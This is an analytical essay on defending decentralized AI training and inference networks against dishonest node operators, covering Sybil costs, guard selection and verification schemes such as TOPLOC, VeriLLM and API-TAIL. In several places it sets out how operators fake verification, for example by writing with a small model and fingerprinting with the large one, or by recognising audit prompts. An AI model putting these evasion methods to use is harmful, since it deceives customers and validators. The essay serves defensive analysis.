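A whitelist is the only one of these methods that an attacker can't defeat with money alone, and it comes closest to what Douceur requires. It also limits the network to people the approver already knows or has time to check. INTELLECT-1's 14 nodes were few enough to vet, but that is a very small number for training a large model.

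A hardware minimum protects a network less than it seems to, because an attacker's share of the nodes depends on how their budget compares with everyone else's combined. About 24 nodes submitted work in a typical round of Covenant-72B, and at $50 an hour each they cost their owners about $1,200 an hour. An attacker who spent $550 an hour could add 11 nodes and hold 31% of the total. In a network of consumer cards at $1.25 an hour, the same $550 would buy 440 nodes, which would also be 31% if honest people ran 960. A high minimum does leave fewer nodes to examine, but it also turns away honest people whose machines would have diluted the attacker's share.

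Nodes also have to meet the hardware requirement continuously. Otherwise, as Douceur's argument predicts, an attacker could rent eight B200 chips for an hour and use them to register one identity after another. Training runs naturally limit this because every node owes a new result in every round, so each identity needs its own chips or a way to fake the work. Inference nodes are often idle, so one machine can answer for several identities as long as they don't all get prompts at the same moment. The network would have to send prompts to all of them at once to detect this.

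A fee makes each additional identity cost something even if the attacker already owns the hardware. The fee stops fake nodes only if it exceeds what a fake node can earn before the network removes it. An honest newcomer with slow equipment may never earn the fee back.

Deposits deter cheating mainly when the network can detect it. Suppose a network asks for $1,000 per node and catches one in ten cheating nodes each month. At 6% annual interest, the deposit costs a cheat $5 a month in interest, plus an expected $100 from getting caught. If the network catches nobody, the cheat loses only the $5. An honest operator also loses the $5, and can lose the $1,000 if a faulty chip produces results that look like cheating.

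### Stake and earnings on Bittensor

On Bittensor, money also affects participants after they join. Each subnet's miners do the AI work, and its validators score that work, with each validator's scores weighted by its stake. Miners can hold a stake too. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 121,567 accounts in 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company.

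Earnings followed stake more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation between stake and earnings ranged from about 0.50 to 0.80 across subnets, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rise in lockstep. The correlation between performance and earnings was only 0.10 to 0.30. For validators, the correlations with earnings were 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for performance. Miners with more stake didn't perform noticeably better.

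In these figures, stake predicted earnings much better than performance did, but that doesn't mean stake caused the earnings. Bittensor pays in the same currency that counts as stake, so a miner who earned well and kept the money would also have a large stake. The performance score is based on agreement among validators, which may be a poor measure of quality. Bittensor also changed its reward system the day after the data ends, so the figures may not describe the network today.

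In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the accounts together held a majority, which would let them decide whose work counted. Since one person can own many accounts, even fewer people could control that majority.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each account and counting large stakes less than proportionally. They calculate that a cap would force an attacker to recruit more accounts to reach a majority. But one person can open many accounts. If a network scored each account by the base-10 logarithm of its stake, an account with 1,000 coins would score 3, while ten accounts with 100 coins each would score 20 in total. The owner of the 1,000 coins would therefore gain by splitting them up.

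This dilemma applies to any network that weights participants by money. If influence is proportional to money, nobody gains by splitting their money between accounts, but the richest keep control. Favouring small holders encourages the rich to pose as many small holders, and preventing that requires knowing which accounts have the same owner.

Tor's consensus weight is proportional to the bandwidth a relay provides. A rich operator can still get a large share of the traffic, but at least the money goes into bandwidth that Tor's users can use.

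### Should a network pay its operators?

In 2023, a cryptocurrency scheme called ATOR began rewarding people for running Tor relays. In November the Tor Project proposed removing the relays linked to the scheme, and the directory authorities voted to do so. *Safeguarding the Tor network* (isabela, 2023) gives the reasons. Some of the relays broke Tor's requirements, and some operators didn't understand which project they were contributing to or were running relays in countries where doing so was dangerous. The promise of money could also attract people with bad intentions and weaken the volunteer spirit that keeps Tor running.

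The ATOR token fell from about $2 to below $1, and more than 1,000 nodes reportedly shut down, according to a SecurityWeek report quoted in *Tor Project removed several relays associated with a suspicious cryptocurrency scheme* (Paganini, 2023). ATOR's developers said they would build their own network.

The removal had a downside for Tor, because nobody had shown that these relays were spying on users or tampering with traffic, and some of their operators had joined in good faith. In the forum discussion of *Safeguarding the Tor network*, an operator who supported the ban complained that the Tor Project had waited for months while the scheme grew. A Tor representative replied that the Tor Project had been in contact with the scheme's developers and that it had not been clear at first that the association was harmful. A written policy on payments would have saved both sides some trouble.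 *Guidelines for sustainability and incentivization proposals in the Tor Community*, proposed in June 2024, favours rewards such as public thanks and Tor merchandise.

The main argument for paying relay operators is that it could increase capacity. Virebent's *OnionCoin*, a June 2026 proposal for a new currency to reward relays, argues that operators who pay for servers and earn nothing tend to quit, and that those who stay gather at a few cheap hosting companies. Payment could attract more operators and so reduce any hostile operator's share of the network.

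But payment could make the clustering worse, because operators who run relays for profit will look for the cheapest host. The Tor Project's researchers listed loss of geographic diversity among the risks, along with legal liability and reliance on a central party to handle the money. isabela did not rule out a sound payment scheme, and noted that Tor already supports associations that run relays on donated money, which covers operators' costs without offering anyone a profit for adding a fake relay.

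Volunteers can run a Tor relay on a cheap server, but a Covenant-72B node costs about $1,200 a day, and few people will donate that. Large AI networks will probably have to pay node operators, which will attract the cheats that Tor has mostly avoided by relying on volunteers. If the checks are good, paying for checked work is safer than paying per node, which invites Sybil attacks.

### Measuring capacity instead of asking

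Once a node has joined, the network has to decide how much work to send it. Early versions of Tor relied on each relay's own report of its bandwidth. *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor* (Bauer, McCoy and colleagues, 2007) showed how attackers could exploit this, using a separate Tor network with 60 honest relays and 6 hostile ones. The hostile relays could have run on ordinary home connections, but they reported high speeds and long uptimes, and Tor verified neither claim.

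In the experiment, the hostile relays compromised more than 46% of new users' attempts to build a path. If users had picked relays evenly, those relays would have held both ends of less than 1% of paths.

A relay's consensus weight now combines its own report with measurements from scanners that about six of the directory authorities run. This makes lying harder, but Sendner and colleagues found in a private test network that hostile operators can still inflate their measured capacity. The defence they discuss includes looking for relays that share a machine. That search must again meet Douceur's condition that a test cover all the suspects at once.

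For AI networks, it is better to measure nodes through real work. A node that claims to have a fast graphics card can prove it by returning correct answers quickly, and a coordinator can then raise or lower its share of prompts according to what it delivered that week. This also limits what a slow node can gain by exaggerating its speed, because it will fail to finish the extra work.

### Drawing nodes at random

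If nodes can choose their own work, a spy could request a particular customer's prompts, and colluding nodes could volunteer to check one another's work. A cheat could take only the easy problems, which is one reason INTELLECT-2 does not let its workers choose their prompts.

When a network assigns work at random, colluding nodes get the same task only by chance. Suppose an attacker runs 10% of the nodes, and the network gives each task to three nodes and accepts the majority answer. The attacker controls at least two of the three in about 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). With 25% of the nodes, this rises to about 16%. An attacker who can choose where their nodes go can control the majority on any task they want.

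The draw must also be hard to repeat. If a node can leave and rejoin under a new name, an attacker can keep trying until they get a position they want. Waiting times slow these attempts down, and registration fees make each one cost money.

Tor users' own software picks the path, so the directory authorities can't send a particular user to a particular relay. In many AI networks, a coordinator assigns the work, and a dishonest coordinator could quietly route all of one customer's prompts to a node of its choice. Users would be better protected if their own software picked nodes at random from a signed public list, as in Tor, or if anyone could recompute the coordinator's random selection afterwards.

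### Why Tor users keep one guard

Random assignment protects a person less the more times they draw. Suppose hostile operators hold 10% of Tor's guard capacity and 10% of its exit capacity. A random path has a hostile relay at both ends with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. A user who builds 100 paths, each with a newly drawn guard and exit, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of building at least one such path.

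Now suppose each user picks one guard at random and keeps it. About 90% of users get an honest guard, and none of their paths can have hostile relays at both ends. The rest get a hostile guard, and each of their paths has a 10% chance of reaching a hostile exit. After 100 paths each, nearly all of the users with a hostile guard will have had at least one path with hostile relays at both ends.

| After 100 paths | New guard for each path | One fixed guard |
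|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one exposed path | 63% | 10% |
| Exposed paths per user, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Exposed paths per affected user, on average | 1.6 | 10 |

The fixed guard concentrates exposed paths on fewer people without reducing the total number. That is a good trade if a single exposure does most of the harm, as it often does in Tor, where linking a dissident to a banned website once may be enough for an arrest.

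Tor introduced guards in May 2006 to stop attackers from repeatedly breaking a user's paths until the user picked a bad one. According to Bauer and colleagues, each user then had three guards by default. In this example, that gives a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of having at least one hostile guard, and using a single guard lowers the chance to 10%.

The protection lasts only as long as the user keeps the guard. Sendner and colleagues put the usual period at two to three months, so a user goes through four to six guards a year. If 10% of guard capacity is hostile, the chance of drawing at least one hostile guard in a year is 34% to 47%. A longer period would lower that chance, but users who drew a hostile guard would keep it for longer.

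### Choosing an inference provider

The same arithmetic applies to inference, but the odds are worse for the user. A Tor attacker needs to control both ends of a path, while a single hostile inference node is enough if it can read the prompt. If 10% of the nodes are hostile, a user who sends 100 prompts, each to a randomly chosen node, has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of avoiding all the hostile ones. A user who picks one node at random and stays with it has a 90% chance of never sending a prompt to a hostile node.

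Random routing is even worse for chat, because chat software normally sends the whole conversation so far with each new message, for context. If ten messages go to ten different nodes, the last node receives everything. A network should at least keep each conversation on one node.

Staying with one provider has a drawback for the tenth of users whose provider is hostile. That provider sees everything they send and can build a detailed picture of them over months, while a hostile node under random routing would get scattered fragments. A user who fears leaking a single secret should still stay with one provider. Someone who would be harmed only by a complete profile, and whose individual messages are never sensitive, might do better to spread prompts across providers. Most people with something to hide are probably in the first group, because one message can expose a password, a medical question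 or unpublished code.

Users can also do better than picking a provider at random by choosing one with a known name and a contract, and accepting a higher price. They should be careful with low prices and long good records, since a hostile operator can offer low prices and build a good record too.

A fixed provider that runs a cheaper model than promised will give poor answers every time, which is easier to detect than an occasional bad answer. Users can send the same harmless test questions to the fixed provider and several others and compare the answers, while sending private questions only to the fixed provider.

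### Why fixed assignment does not protect a training run

Tor's guards work because each user draws them separately, so one user's hostile guard doesn't affect another user who drew an honest one. In training, a hostile node can affect the whole model, because the network merges many nodes' work into one set of weights.

In an average Covenant-72B round, the validator merged 17 pseudo-gradients. If 10% of the submissions were hostile and the validator had picked at random, the chance of at least one hostile update in the merge would have been 83% (1 − 0.9¹⁷). If the validator had instead kept the same 17 nodes throughout the run, the chance that the group included a hostile node would still have been 83%, and that node would have contributed to every round.

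The closest equivalent to a Tor guard would be to divide the nodes into small permanent groups and let each group train its own model. Some groups would have no hostile members. But nodes join a decentralized run to pool their computing power, and each group would have only a fraction of it. Combining the groups' models at the end would let hostile nodes affect the result again.

Admission rules and random placement can reduce the number of hostile nodes in a training run and make it harder for them to gather in one place, but they can't confine the damage from those that get in. A training network therefore has to rely much more heavily than Tor on checking each contribution before merging it.

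## Checking that a node ran the right model

The main cheat to check for in inference is *model substitution*, in which a node runs a smaller, compressed or altered model and collects payment for the agreed one. Compressing an 8-billion-parameter model from the usual 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory it needs from about 16 GB to about 4 GB, so a dishonest node can serve it from a much cheaper GPU.

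### Doing the work twice

*BOINC* (2019) describes the software that many volunteer computing projects use to compare several computers' answers to the same job. Its server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their answers match. If they don't, it sends the job to more computers until enough results match or it reaches a limit. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), Einstein@Home, which searches telescope data for pulsars, required three results per job in its first year and then two matching ones from different volunteers.

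Duplicating jobs halved SETI@home's effective computing power, according to *SETI@home* (2025), so the project gradually stopped duplicating jobs for computers that returned several correct results in a row. This brought the total work close to one computation per job. The server still checked these computers with an occasional duplicate, and a computer that failed a check had to return another run of correct results before its jobs stopped being duplicated again.

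*Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* compares voting with spot checks. Voting among copies of a task cuts the error rate exponentially as the number of copies grows, but it at least doubles the work and works poorly when there are many saboteurs. Spot checks add only a fraction to the work but reduce errors more slowly.

Both approaches need results that can be compared. In volunteer projects, different processors gave results that differed in the last digits, so SETI@home accepted small differences. BOINC can group computers with matching hardware and software so that honest members of a group return identical results.

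Language models make the comparison much harder. A model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so two honest nodes will produce different answers to the same prompt. Always taking the most likely token removes this randomness but doesn't fully solve the problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that did this with one prompt, ran it through the same software 1,000 times, and got 80 different texts.

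The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of card, the software and how many prompts it is handling at once. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token ranks highest, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

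### TOPLOC's fingerprints

A check can avoid most of this by comparing numbers inside the model instead of the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), a paper from Prime Intellect, proposed a way to do this with very little data. The node publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of its computation that it cannot later change without being noticed, and a validator recomputes the fingerprint.

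1. As the node generates its answer, it looks at the activations of the model's last layer. For every 32 new tokens it picks out the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial, a curve with 128 coefficients, that passes through all 128 points. The coefficients take 2 bytes each, and with 2 more bytes for decoding, the fingerprint comes to 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes for an 8-billion-parameter model.
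3. The node sends the fingerprints along with its answer.
4. The validator feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the agreed model and finds the 128 largest values in the same places.
5. The validator compares the two sets and accepts the answer if they are close enough.

Recomputing an answer is faster than generating it because a model needs a separate pass for each token it writes, while a validator that already has the text can process all of it in one pass. Ong and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues put it at 3 to 5 times for processing text in bulk in practice. A larger speedup lets a network check more answers with the same computing power.

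Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding errors affect small ones most. A small value left after two nearly equal numbers cancel may be mostly error. The validator allows some differences in the values it compares. A computer stores a number roughly as scientific notation does, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. At 16-bit precision, the validator rejects the answer if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas, which run from 0 to 127, and rejects the answer if they differ by more than 10 on average or if the median difference exceeds 8.

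In the main test, four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters each answered 2,000 prompts, and each model checked all the answers. Every answer passed only when checked by the model that wrote it. The validator also rejected every answer from nodes that had added a hidden instruction, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement. Honest answers passed even when the node and the validator used different graphics cards or different implementations of the model's attention step. The largest honest errors in these hardware and software tests were 28 mismatched exponents and an average mantissa difference of 6.3, which were far below the limit for exponents and fairly close to it for mantissas.

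These perfect scores may not carry over to a new model or card, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying error statistics from the same experiments. Zero errors in 2,000 honest answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, which would mean 1,500 false accusations per million checks. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and warned that customers might search for prompts that make honest nodes fail. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that a single threshold for all models does not work for minor deviations such as quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). Their alternative, which compresses the activations with a random projection, caught 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens of output.

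A dishonest node can exploit any tolerance in the check. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. In tests with ordinary inference software, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as they used the same card type, software versions, number format, division of the model among cards and number of simultaneous prompts, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. A node could report these settings with its answer, and the validator could then demand an exact match. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia card types on an ordinary processor, and ran a whole 4-billion-parameter model through it.

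This looks practical in a data centre with one type of card. But a network of strangers has dozens of card types, and its validators would need either a matching card for each type or much slower emulation. Networks that accept consumer hardware will probably keep using tolerances for a while.

### The checks in INTELLECT-2

TOPLOC tests only whether the agreed model produces the given activations on a given text. A node that generates rollouts can cheat in other ways, so Prime Intellect used more checks alongside TOPLOC for INTELLECT-2.

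| Check | What the validator tests | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The TOPLOC fingerprint matches the validator's own | Running a smaller or altered model |
| Termination | The answer reaches the length limit, or ends with a stop token that the model rated above 10% likely | Stopping early to save work |
| Token sampling | The chosen tokens are as likely under the agreed model as they should be | Writing the text with another model |
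| Fixed prompts | The node answered the prompts that its seed assigned | Picking easy prompts or reusing old ones |
| Value bounds | Rewards and similar numbers lie in the allowed range | Absurd values that distort training |
| File format | The training software can load the file | Crashing the training run |

The seed for the fixed prompts is the node's address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of files the node has already submitted in that step. Anyone who knows these three numbers can repeat the draw, so a validator can see at once whether the node swapped a hard problem for an easy one.

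The other rules are less precise. A model that samples at random will sometimes stop where the probability of stopping was only 5%, and the termination rule rejects that output even if the node was honest. The value check would catch a task reward of 50, since only 0 and 1 are possible, but not a reward of 1 reported for a wrong answer. None of the checks measures whether a rollout is good training data, so poisoned rollouts can get through.

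Making the fingerprints slowed the nodes by only about 1%. Prime Intellect's own validators checked a random subset of the submissions, typically within a minute. If a file failed, Prime Intellect removed the node from the pool, and the node lost deposited money or earned rewards as a penalty, which is called *slashing*.

### Writing with a small model and fingerprinting with the large one

The token sampling check is needed because TOPLOC can't detect that a smaller model wrote the text. Suppose an answer costs $1.00 to write with the agreed large model and $0.10 with a small one. If bulk processing is 25 times cheaper than writing, one pass of the large model over the finished answer costs $0.04. A dishonest node can write the answer with the small model, run the large model over it once to make the fingerprints, and spend $0.14 instead of $1.00. The fingerprints will be correct because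 the validator also runs the large model over the same text.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint of only the model's internal values proves that the sequence and the activations are consistent, but the text could have come from anywhere.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) claims to close this gap, but Karvonen and colleagues count it among the methods that cannot verify sampling, and they seem to be right. LOGIC is the checking method of Inference.net, a company that says its open network has had up to 10,000 graphics cards. Each node reports the probabilities that its model gave to the most likely next tokens, and a validator recomputes them at ten random places in the answer. In Singh's test, the method clearly distinguished a 3-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one and from an 8-bit version of itself. But the dishonest nodes in that test reported the probabilities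 of the model they were really running. A dishonest node could instead run the large model over the finished text and report the large model's probabilities.

To close the gap, a check has to look at which tokens the node chose. INTELLECT-2's validators compute how likely each token of the answer is under the agreed model. The values cluster near 1 if that model wrote the text, but a second cluster appears near 0 if a smaller model did, because the small model sometimes picks tokens that the large one would almost never use. Prime Intellect's description of the check gives no error rates. A dishonest node can also weaken tests of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the *temperature* of a 4-bit model, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until its text was on average as likely as the real model's. A detector based on average likelihood then did hardly better than chance.

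Karvonen and colleagues' own method gives the node less freedom in choosing tokens. Inference software commonly picks a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the network fixes the seed for these random numbers, the validator can predict which token an honest node would pick at each position. Rounding makes some predictions wrong, but more than 98% of tokens matched in their tests. The network has to set the seed itself, because a node that chose its own could keep trying seeds until it found one that suited it.

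With a shared seed, 300 tokens of output were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model writes mostly the same tokens as the original. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the test could distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 when the node and the validator used the same type of card, but not when the honest nodes used a mixture of types. The node does no extra work, which makes this the most attractive of these tests wherever the network controls the software.

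### SYNTHETIC-2 and its 37 penalties

The largest public test of these checks is Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Over three days in summer 2025, 1,253 graphics cards generated four million answers to reasoning problems, for use as training data. Some of the models were too big for one machine, so each node in a group held some of the layers. A new version of TOPLOC checked the group's final result first. If the result failed, the validator replayed the layers stage by stage to find the first faulty node, so that only that node was penalized. This version also checked the sampling with reproducible random numbers, as in the shared-seed method. The median check used a twenty-fifth of the original computation.

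Over the whole run, the system imposed 37 penalties. Prime Intellect describes this as a false positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 divided by four million. That figure counts all 37 as mistakes, but the announcement doesn't explain how the company knew, and some of the penalties may have hit real cheats. The announcement also doesn't mention planting cheats to test the system or catching any, so the run doesn't show how many cheats the checks would miss.

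The share of nodes penalized also matters to the people who ran them. The run included 92 machines with eight cards each and 517 other cards, so it had at most 609 nodes. If each of the 37 penalties hit a different node, at least 6% of the nodes lost money within three days. That would be a poor deal for honest contributors if all the penalties were false alarms. But one faulty machine could have received many of the penalties.

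So SYNTHETIC-2 is good evidence that the checks run with little compute on mixed hardware at scale and rarely reject an answer. A better test would include nodes that secretly cheat on the organisers' behalf, at a known rate and with several methods. The organisers could then report how many the validators caught.

### Checking without a trusted validator

In INTELLECT-2, everyone has to trust Prime Intellect's validators. A validator could approve a friend's bad work or reject a competitor's good work. Letting strangers do the checking raises another problem, which researchers call the verifier's dilemma. If 99% of answers are honest, a verifier who approves everything without checking is right 99% of the time and does none of the computation.

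*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network in which the same machines write answers and check one another's. A verifier feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, as in TOPLOC. The network picks verifiers using random numbers that anyone can check afterwards. Both kinds of job arrive in the same format, so a node can't identify the checks and skip work only on those. Each verifier must also submit internal values from randomly chosen places in the computation. Verifiers commit to their values before anyone reveals theirs, so they can't copy one another.

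A small group of verifiers can still have a hostile majority by chance. If 20% of verifiers are hostile, a random group of five has a hostile majority in about 5.8% of cases. VeriLLM allows one appeal of a disputed decision to a newly drawn group. If that group also has five members, both groups have a hostile majority in only about 0.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues use game theory to argue that the possibility of this one appeal is enough to make honest voting each verifier's best choice, provided most verifiers in the whole network are honest. An operator with many identities could break that condition, so the guarantee depends on the network's rules for admitting verifiers.

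Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% as much compute as inference. They calculate this as the prompt's share of all the tokens, which is 1% only when the answer is about 99 times as long as the prompt. For a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer, the same formula gives 50%. The 1% estimate therefore fits long reasoning answers better than ordinary chat.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require the validator to run the model. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The node records the 32 strongest features at every position of its answer and commits to the whole record. The validator chooses which positions to inspect only after the node has committed, then compares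 the features there with a public library of 96 reference prompts. If a node learned about the inspection before committing, it could serve customers from a cheap model and answer the validator from the real one.

Liu tried 17 ways of faking the record, including training the substitute model to imitate the real one's features, and the verifier rejected them all. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time when the node handled 32 prompts at once, and 18.5% when it handled one. The models were small, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters.

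A node can still generate text with a small model and run the real model alongside it to produce the record. Liu found that this saved only about 3% compared with honest service, so there was little reason to do it. That measurement comes from a single system and is hard to reconcile with SYNTHETIC-2, where one pass over finished text took a twenty-fifth of the compute needed to generate it. If that ratio holds for other nodes, cheating with a small model would be worthwhile against Liu's method too, and the method would also need a check on sampling.

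### Ranking answers instead of checking models

A network could check whether an answer is good instead of which model produced it. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several nodes answer the same question, usually with different models, and then judge one another's answers in pairs. A statistical model uses these judgements to score each answer's quality and rank the answers. An answer with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Judgements from nodes with a good record as judges count for more.

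On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the top-ranked answers were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% when the same models simply voted. A node that secretly uses a weak model will tend to rank low and lose influence, regardless of how it produced the answer.

But a customer who needs a particular model, for instance to repeat an experiment, has no assurance about which model replied. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each judge makes three comparisons for every participating node and writes 50 to 100 tokens of reasoning for each comparison. Ten nodes would write 300 comparisons, or 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, on top of the ten answers. Every node that answers or judges can also read the prompt.

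### What a zero-knowledge proof can establish

A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference gives the strongest guarantee. The node sends a short cryptographic proof that a model with particular weights produced this output from this input. The verifier can check the proof quickly without rerunning the model or seeing the weights, and nobody has to trust a validator or assume an honest majority.

*NanoZK* makes such proofs layer by layer, so several machines can work on them at once. Each layer's proof includes fingerprints of the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each input fingerprint matches the previous layer's output fingerprint. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, the complete proof is about 83 KB.

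Making the proof is the slow part. *NanoZK* measured complete layers only at a sixth of GPT-2's width and projected the rest, estimating about 14 minutes to prove one pass through GPT-2 Small, or about 2 minutes with 12 graphics cards. It is meant for cases where someone can wait, such as medical or legal records, rather than live conversation. For larger models, Ong and colleagues extrapolated from an earlier system, zkLLM. They estimated that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days for the commitment and another 18 days for the proof step. They assumed a separate proof for each token, so a more efficient method might be faster. At current speeds, an open network could use these proofs for rare audits at most.

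A valid proof can fail to show that a model needs as much computation as its advertised size suggests. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) examines services that publish a model's structure but keep its weights secret. The proof shows that the answer follows from the secret weights the provider committed to, but a provider could advertise a very large model, do the work of a small one, and still produce valid proofs. Most networks of strangers' computers run models with public weights, so the verifier can require the commitment to match the published model, which prevents the provider from choosing its own weights.

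| Method | Extra cost | What one has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of every job | 100%, less with trust records | That the two nodes don't collude | Most differences in generated text |
| TOPLOC | About 1% for the node, plus about 4% of the original work per checked answer | The validators | Text written by a small model |
| VeriLLM | About 1% when answers are long | An honest majority of all verifiers | Deviations within its tolerance |
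| Committed feature traces | 2.1% in large batches | That running both models saves nothing | Perhaps text written by a small model |
| Peer ranking | Several answers plus hundreds of comparisons | The judges with the best records | Which model ran |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes to days per answer | Cryptography | Hollow models, if the weights are secret |

### Testing a provider that won't cooperate

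All of these methods except peer ranking need the node to send something extra or to run the network's software, but many customers buy from providers that return only text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes checks that need the provider's help from audits that a customer can run alone.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such audits are useful. It examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found 17 of these services used in the work behind 187 research papers, and they tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven offerings failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On a set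 of medical questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84%, and the shadow versions scored about 37%.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score might come from an unstable service rather than a different model. A fingerprint match supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it or show intent. A provider that passes the test can also change its model later.

Detection is harder if the provider swaps the model on only some requests. Honest providers also use different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own hidden instructions, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes these swaps from honest differences by looking at single answers. The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs the advertised model over the answers to measure how surprising each one is. An honest provider's settings make the whole batch somewhat more or less surprising,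 so the auditor finds a single temperature at which the batch looks normal on average, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. A few are normal, and the auditor learns how many to expect by generating honest answers under 16 to 19 different settings.

The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and the audit also takes a few minutes on a graphics card. At each of 26 endpoints, the test wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. When the provider replaced 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never caught this kind of partial substitution. *API-TAIL* failed completely in one case, where the replacement was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings.

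The 6.9% false alarm rate also limits how a network can use the result. An honest provider audited 20 times at that rate has a 76% chance of failing at least once, so a single failure justifies another test but is weak grounds for seizing a deposit.

The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method works only for open models. Any black-box test also fails if the provider recognises it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes one possible attacker as a provider that knows published test prompts and sends them to the real model. Volunteers who scan Tor's exits for tampering face the same trick. *API-TAIL* took the sensible precaution of drawing its prompts from ordinary conversations, code and mathematics.

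### How many answers to check

A network that can check answers still has to decide how many to check. Suppose validators check a random 5% of jobs, a node handles 1,000 jobs, and it cheats on a random 10% of them. Any given job has a 0.5% chance (0.05 × 0.10) of being both dishonest and checked. The node gets caught at least once with a probability of about 99.3%:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

This assumes that a check always detects cheating. If it does so only half the time, the probability of detection falls to about 92%. Sampling works well against nodes that cheat to save money, because they have to cheat often. It also requires that nodes not know which jobs will be checked, so validators should choose the jobs after the node has committed to its answers.

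A deposit turns the chance of getting caught into a price. Say a cheat gains *g* on a job that nobody checks, and loses a deposit *D* if someone does. With a checking rate *p*, the expected profit from cheating on one job is

(1 − p)g − pD

Cheating loses money on average when the deposit *D* is larger than *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *g* is the gain from cheating on one job and *p* is the share of jobs checked. If 5% of jobs are checked, the deposit must exceed 19 times the gain, so 20 cents is enough when cheating saves a node one cent per job. If checks catch only half of the cheating they examine, the effective rate is 2.5% and the deposit must exceed 39 times the gain.

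Real deposits have to be much larger because checks take time. If a node cheats on 1,000 jobs and collects payment before the first check comes back, it keeps the gain on about 950 of them and will almost certainly lose its deposit, but only once. The deposit therefore has to exceed 950 times the gain per job. Holding back payment until the checks are finished is a cheaper solution and keeps out fewer honest newcomers than a large deposit would.

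The checks can also penalize honest operators. At the 5% rate, a node that does 10,000 jobs faces about 500 checks. With a false alarm rate of 0.15%, which the TOPLOC tests could not rule out, an honest node has a 53% chance of at least one wrongful penalty. At the rate Prime Intellect calculated for SYNTHETIC-2, the chance is about 0.5%. Before taking a node's deposit, a network should have another validator repeat the check, preferably on the same type of card the node used.

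Random checks offer much less protection when an attacker cares about one particular answer. A node that works honestly for months and then gives one chosen customer a bad answer escapes a 5% check 95% of the time. Deposits don't help much either. If the bad answer is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the deposit would have to exceed $190,000 to make the attack unprofitable, which is too much to require of someone with a gaming PC.

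The remedy is to check every answer that customer receives. Rerunning the model would double the computation, but at the 25-fold saving measured in SYNTHETIC-2, checking every answer takes about 4% of the original computation. A network with 1,000 busy graphics cards would need roughly 40 more for validation. Customers who don't want to pay to have every answer checked could choose the important ones after receiving them, when the node can no longer change its fingerprints.

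## Checking weight updates in pre-training

A validator can check a finished answer with a small fraction of the computation used to write it. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, has no such shortcut. A node that holds a full copy of the model trains alone for many steps, and repeating its work means running every step again. A network without enough computing power to do everything twice can recompute only disputed work, merge updates so that no single one has much influence, or measure whether each update improves the model.

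### Recomputing only the disputed step

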